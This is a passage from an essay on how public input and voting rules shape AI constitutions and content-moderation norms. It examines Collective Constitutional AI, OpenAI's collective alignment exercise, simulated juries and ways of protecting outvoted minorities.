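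The smaller group can block a principle it dislikes, which it could not do under a simple majority vote. But it cannot get its own priority adopted, even if most of the larger group supports it. A minority too small to form its own group can lose even if all its members object. In the last row, such a minority makes up a tenth of the larger group, and none of its members agree, while 95% of the rest of the group does.

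*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. That description understates how well the process protects the smaller of the two groups, but it is right about the minorities within each group.

The rule also eliminated some of the hardest questions. One statement put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. The constitution contains neither because the two groups did not agree on them. Three of the researchers' starting statements were about prioritizing the needs of marginalized communities, correcting historical injustices and respecting non-Western perspectives. None of the constitution's 75 principles corresponds to these, although Anthropic's constitution had four about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less wealthy societies. The public version does include being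 understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them, which Anthropic's did not. Minority interests could therefore survive if most people shared the concern.

The rule would not decide whether our comment is harmful. If A and B were the two opinion groups, a proposal to treat the comment as harmful would score 0.14 (1/7 × 1), and a proposal to treat it as harmless would score 0 (6/7 × 0). A constitution can leave out both proposals, but the platform must still keep or remove the comment.

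Huang and colleagues report that participants mostly agreed with one another, and see this as a sign that public input could cross partisan lines. Participants may have agreed largely because the statements were so general. Under one principle, the chatbot should choose the response that least promotes hate speech. Members of groups A and B could all support that principle and still disagree about whether our comment is hate speech. The researchers acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but not on how to apply it. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

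### What changed in the model

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution. One used the public's and the other used Anthropic's. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who chatted with both found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model was less biased on all nine dimensions, including disability. It also answered some questions that the other model avoided. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real.

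However, the public model was two to three points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, on a test that compares a model's answers with opinion polls. Huang and colleagues think it scored lower because it followed the public's wish for impartiality and so declined to give an opinion more often. People may want a chatbot to behave differently from themselves, so similarity to their opinions is a poor test of whether a developer has respected their choice.

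None of these tests directly measures whether the model follows its constitution. The researchers also did not break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups. That caution is understandable, but readers cannot tell from the analysis whether a racial or religious minority was regularly outvoted.

The participants had more influence than annotators usually do, since they could propose principles as well as judge them. But the researchers chose which public to consult, the voting rule and the threshold, and they merged and reworded the statements. Participants did not discuss the statements with one another, and Huang and colleagues suggest that deliberation could produce a more considered result.

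### Who approves a company's rules

OpenAI ran a later exercise to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to read English. Each person saw between five and 20 prompts on which opinions might differ, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking.

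OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having GPT-5 Thinking apply the document to rank the same responses. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the document. Some of the agreement may therefore come from what the model had already learned about people's preferences rather than from the written rules.

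Researchers and a reasoning model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers had the final say, and they adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected some on principle or because they were not feasible. Changes to the highest-ranking rules were the least likely to succeed. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants.

OpenAI had reasonable grounds for a further review, because participants had judged each prompt separately, without weighing effects such as mass political persuasion. But the reviewers worked for the company whose rules were under review. OpenAI also concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research, so the exercise did little to address the problem of outvoted minorities. The published dataset may be its most useful contribution to that problem, because outsiders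 can use it to study the disagreements.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of public feedback. Anthropic has kept authorship within the company. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the current document, *Claude's Constitution*, as an account of Anthropic's intentions for its chatbot. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that outside experts in fields such as law and philosophy helped. Consulting experts does not let the public decide, however. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* observes that the document does not specify who is in charge of changes or who has to approve them.

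A larger sample would not fix this. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI, roughly fifty times as many people as in either exercise, but gave them no vote on how its models behave. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts.

Governments may find it hard to require more of companies, at least in the United States. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating the contents of AI constitutions raises problems under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government control. A company could still bind itself to accept the result of a public process.

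### Simulated juries

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes to build voting into the AI system itself. Her method has three stages:

1. A model learns a small set of K reward functions that together describe how people's preferences vary. Each person n then has K weights, and the score that person would give a response is w_1v_1 + … + w_Kv_K, where each v is one of the common functions.
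2. When a question arrives, the AI system writes several different answers. A jury of these personal models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. Later, as people's values change, the developer asks new people a few questions, estimates only their weights, and adds them to the pool of jurors.

In jury learning, a practitioner chooses the jury, and the jurors usually decide by majority vote. Freedman's method makes the voting rule a separate component that a developer can replace.

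To demonstrate it, she simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, weighting six moral concerns, such as care, equality and respect for authority, differently for each century. Juries of 30 chose among ten answers to each of three questions. Some juries came from one century, and a mixed jury took equal numbers from all three. She used four voting rules: the Borda count and Copeland's rule, described earlier; plurality, which elects the answer with the most first places; and instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first places and transfers its votes.

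The next table gives the number of the answer that won most often over 200 random draws of each jury.

| Question | 16th century | 20th century | 21st century | Mixed: plurality or instant runoff | Mixed: Borda or Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Marriage | 4 | 6 | 9 (1 under Borda) | 4 | 6 |
| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 9 or 4, depending on the rule | 3 | 3 |

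On gender equality and marriage, the mixed jury chose the 16th century's favourite answer under the rules that count first places, and the 20th century's favourite under the other two rules. This is probably because the 16th-century jurors agreed with one another most, so they ranked the same answer first while the other jurors split their first places. A united minority of a third can therefore win under one rule and lose under another with the same rankings. The result also depended on which jurors were drawn. On marriage, the answer that won most often under instant runoff won in only 41% of the mixed juries.

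Freedman invented the weights and a language model wrote the answers, so the experiment shows that the voting rule can matter but not how often it would matter with real people.

She also proves a limit on how far a jury can drift from the population it represents. Suppose that values move by at most δ between one round of data collection and the next, on a measure of distance between whole populations, and that the jury includes everyone recruited in the last ω rounds. The error is then at most

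error in estimating jurors' weights + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ / 2

The last term comes from the average age of the jurors' answers and equals 2δ with five rounds. Keeping fewer rounds makes the jury more current but increases the sampling error, because the jury is smaller.

This addresses the problem of outdated labels at low cost, but it does not give anyone a vote in the political sense. The jurors are predictions of people's rankings, and those people do not hear the other side or see the options, and cannot object to the rule. Freedman warns that if developers choose the jury, the questions and the voting rule without enough transparency or public input, "the appearance of democratic legitimacy could mask unrepresentative outcomes". The warning also applies to Collective Constitutional AI and OpenAI's exercise, since the organizers chose the rule in both.

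### Who belongs to the public

Even if a company gave up the final say, somebody would still have to decide who takes part. A vote cannot settle this, because somebody would first have to decide who may vote on that. Who takes part can also determine the result. In the earlier weighting example, support for "harmful" was 27% when the annotators were weighted to match the country and 66% when they were weighted to match a forum where group B was the majority.

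In practice, the choice of whom to consult depended partly on convenience. Huang and colleagues chose the American public in part because several of the researchers lived in the United States and knew it well. OpenAI's participants came from more countries, but the English requirement excluded most of the world's population.

One principled answer is to include everyone affected. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines legitimate stakeholders as groups whose welfare, rights, institutional role, expertise or responsibilities a system's decision materially affects. For our comment, that would include group B, the writer and other users of the platform. It might exclude a citizen who never uses the platform but has strong opinions about it.

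People disagree about who is affected. If the comment encourages hostility offline, members of group B who have never visited the platform have a stake in it. If removing it would set a precedent, future writers have a stake too. Whoever rules on these claims has already settled part of the dispute about harm. Bao and colleagues also do not specify how much each stake counts, so under their definition being professionally responsible for the system could count as much as being the target of the comment.

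Others propose consulting a wider public. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI combines global deliberation with local assemblies, and wants a community's decisions about AI to be informed by everyone they affect. A global assembly might set the limits on a widely used chatbot, while a forum's members could set most of the forum's own rules. But if each forum decided everything, group B would be unprotected in forums where it is a small minority.

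No definition is likely to satisfy everybody, but a platform can make its first choice provisional. It could publish its reasons and let people who were left out apply to join, with a body outside the company ruling on their applications. The platform would still make the first decision, but excluded people could challenge it.

### When the same minority loses again

A well-defined public can still vote against group B. If the ten annotators were the whole public and voted according to their labels, they would keep the comment by six to four. Letting them choose the aggregation rule may not help. The members of group A can expect to win most disputes with group B under majority rule, so they have a reason to vote for it. Some may hesitate if they belong to a minority in another respect, such as age or religion, and cannot tell which disputes will come up next. That is a good reason to choose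 the rule before anyone knows which comments it will decide.

Losing a vote is different from having a label discarded, because group B could take part in the argument, know the rule and try again later. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that societies hold together through ways of resolving conflict, even though their members do not share the same aims. On this view, group B has to find the procedure tolerable but does not have to agree that the comment is harmless. A group that loses every time has little reason to tolerate the procedure, so democracies use several protections besides the vote.

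Protected rights exclude some questions from the vote. If users have a right not to face threats, the platform must remove a threat against group B however many people would tolerate it. Rights work best for serious harms that people can define in advance. Somebody would still have to decide whether our comment violates a right and weigh that against the writer's freedom to speak. The disagreement would therefore move to a court or appeals panel, which would at least have to give reasons.

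Supermajority rules, like the cutoffs discussed earlier, protect whichever option is the default. With four votes in ten for removal, our comment stays up if removal requires two thirds of the votes, and comes down if keeping it requires two thirds. A supermajority rule therefore helps group B only if someone has already chosen a default that favours it. The threshold in Collective Constitutional AI had a similar effect, since a proposed principle was left out of the constitution unless it had at least 72.3% support in each opinion group.

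Proportional representation gives a group a share of the seats or results that matches its size. With three seats out of ten, group B would still lose a yes-or-no vote on our comment. The method helps a minority more when the vote selects several items. If the public were selecting ten principles, a proportional rule could let a united group of 30% determine about three, whereas group-aware consensus might let it determine none. Freedman suggests that future juries use a related condition, justified representation, which guarantees sufficiently large groups a voice in the outcome. Groups below the required size would still need other protection.

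Deliberation is the only one of these remedies meant to change people's minds. Suppose two members of group A voted "not harmful" because they did not recognize a slur. If group B's members explain it and persuade them, the vote becomes six to four for removal without any special rule. But discussion can also work against minorities. Valette agrees with the manifesto that dominant participants may prevail when annotators try to agree on a label through discussion. An assembly would need good facilitation, enough members from group B that none of them has to argue alone, and perhaps a secret ballot at the end. It could not discuss millions of comments, so it would have to debate general rules and a sample of hard cases.

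These protections work better together. An assembly could deliberate about the rule, with seats reserved for groups the rule is likely to affect, while a separate appeals body enforces rights that the assembly cannot vote away. Someone has to set up each part, but no single company or majority would control every stage.

### Whether a legitimate rule can be wrong

Kazeev and Phan (2026) object in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that a fair procedure does not guarantee good norms. They argue that majorities have historically endorsed discriminatory rules that failed to meet those majorities' own moral standards. They cite surveys in which most people reject homosexuality across much of the Middle East, sub-Saharan Africa and parts of Eurasia, and a report that 67 countries criminalize consensual same-sex activity. An AI system that followed local majorities in those places would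 harm a minority even if its developer had counted the votes carefully.

One proposal is to set minimum standards that no vote can change. An AI system should aim to give help that works, and it must stay accurate, honest and lawful while doing so. Beyond these standards, it can adapt to people's values on questions where neither side is plainly correct.

Votes need limits because a legitimate procedure can still produce a wrong answer, but the proposed floor protects minorities only weakly. Kazeev and Phan justify each part of it by an outside standard, as when accuracy is checked against reality. They concede that values such as gender roles have no such standard and have to be aggregated. Someone can tell the truth, give competent advice and obey the law while holding that women should not work or that same-sex relationships are wrong. Excluding those views requires a commitment to equal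 rights, which is not on their list. The floor does not settle our comment either, because no outside measurement can determine how much insult a platform should tolerate.

Someone also has to set the floor. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish it with their reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. This brings back several of the conditions for a democratic settlement. A democratic procedure could produce a wrong result, but that doesn't favour leaving the decision to a company, because its staff can be wrong too and group B may have no way to contest their choice.

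### What annotators' labels can add

Perspectivist data could make such a procedure better informed. Before an assembly meets, its organizers can use separate labels to find the kinds of comments that divide people, including those on which a small group regularly loses. They would miss these if they drew up the agenda from majority labels.

During the discussion, researchers could apply each proposed rule to the same past comments and show how often it would override each group. Members could then argue about actual cases. They would still have to judge which rule is fairer, but they would find it harder to call any rule neutral.

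After the vote, new labels could show whether the rule works as its supporters expected, and group B could use them as evidence in an appeal. The labels could also help check the assembly. If group B's members on the panel accept comments that most group B annotators call harmful, the organizers should find out why. Discussion may have changed the members' minds, they may have been pressured, or their views may have been unusual to begin with.

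Annotators have no authority to decide for other people, because developers recruited them to label text and nobody elected them or drew them by lot to represent a public. Labeling gives them no way to respond to an argument or propose a compromise, and predicting their labels does not show that anyone consents to an aggregation rule. If a platform wants to claim that a group had a say, it has to ask the group's members about the rule itself and be willing to change it.
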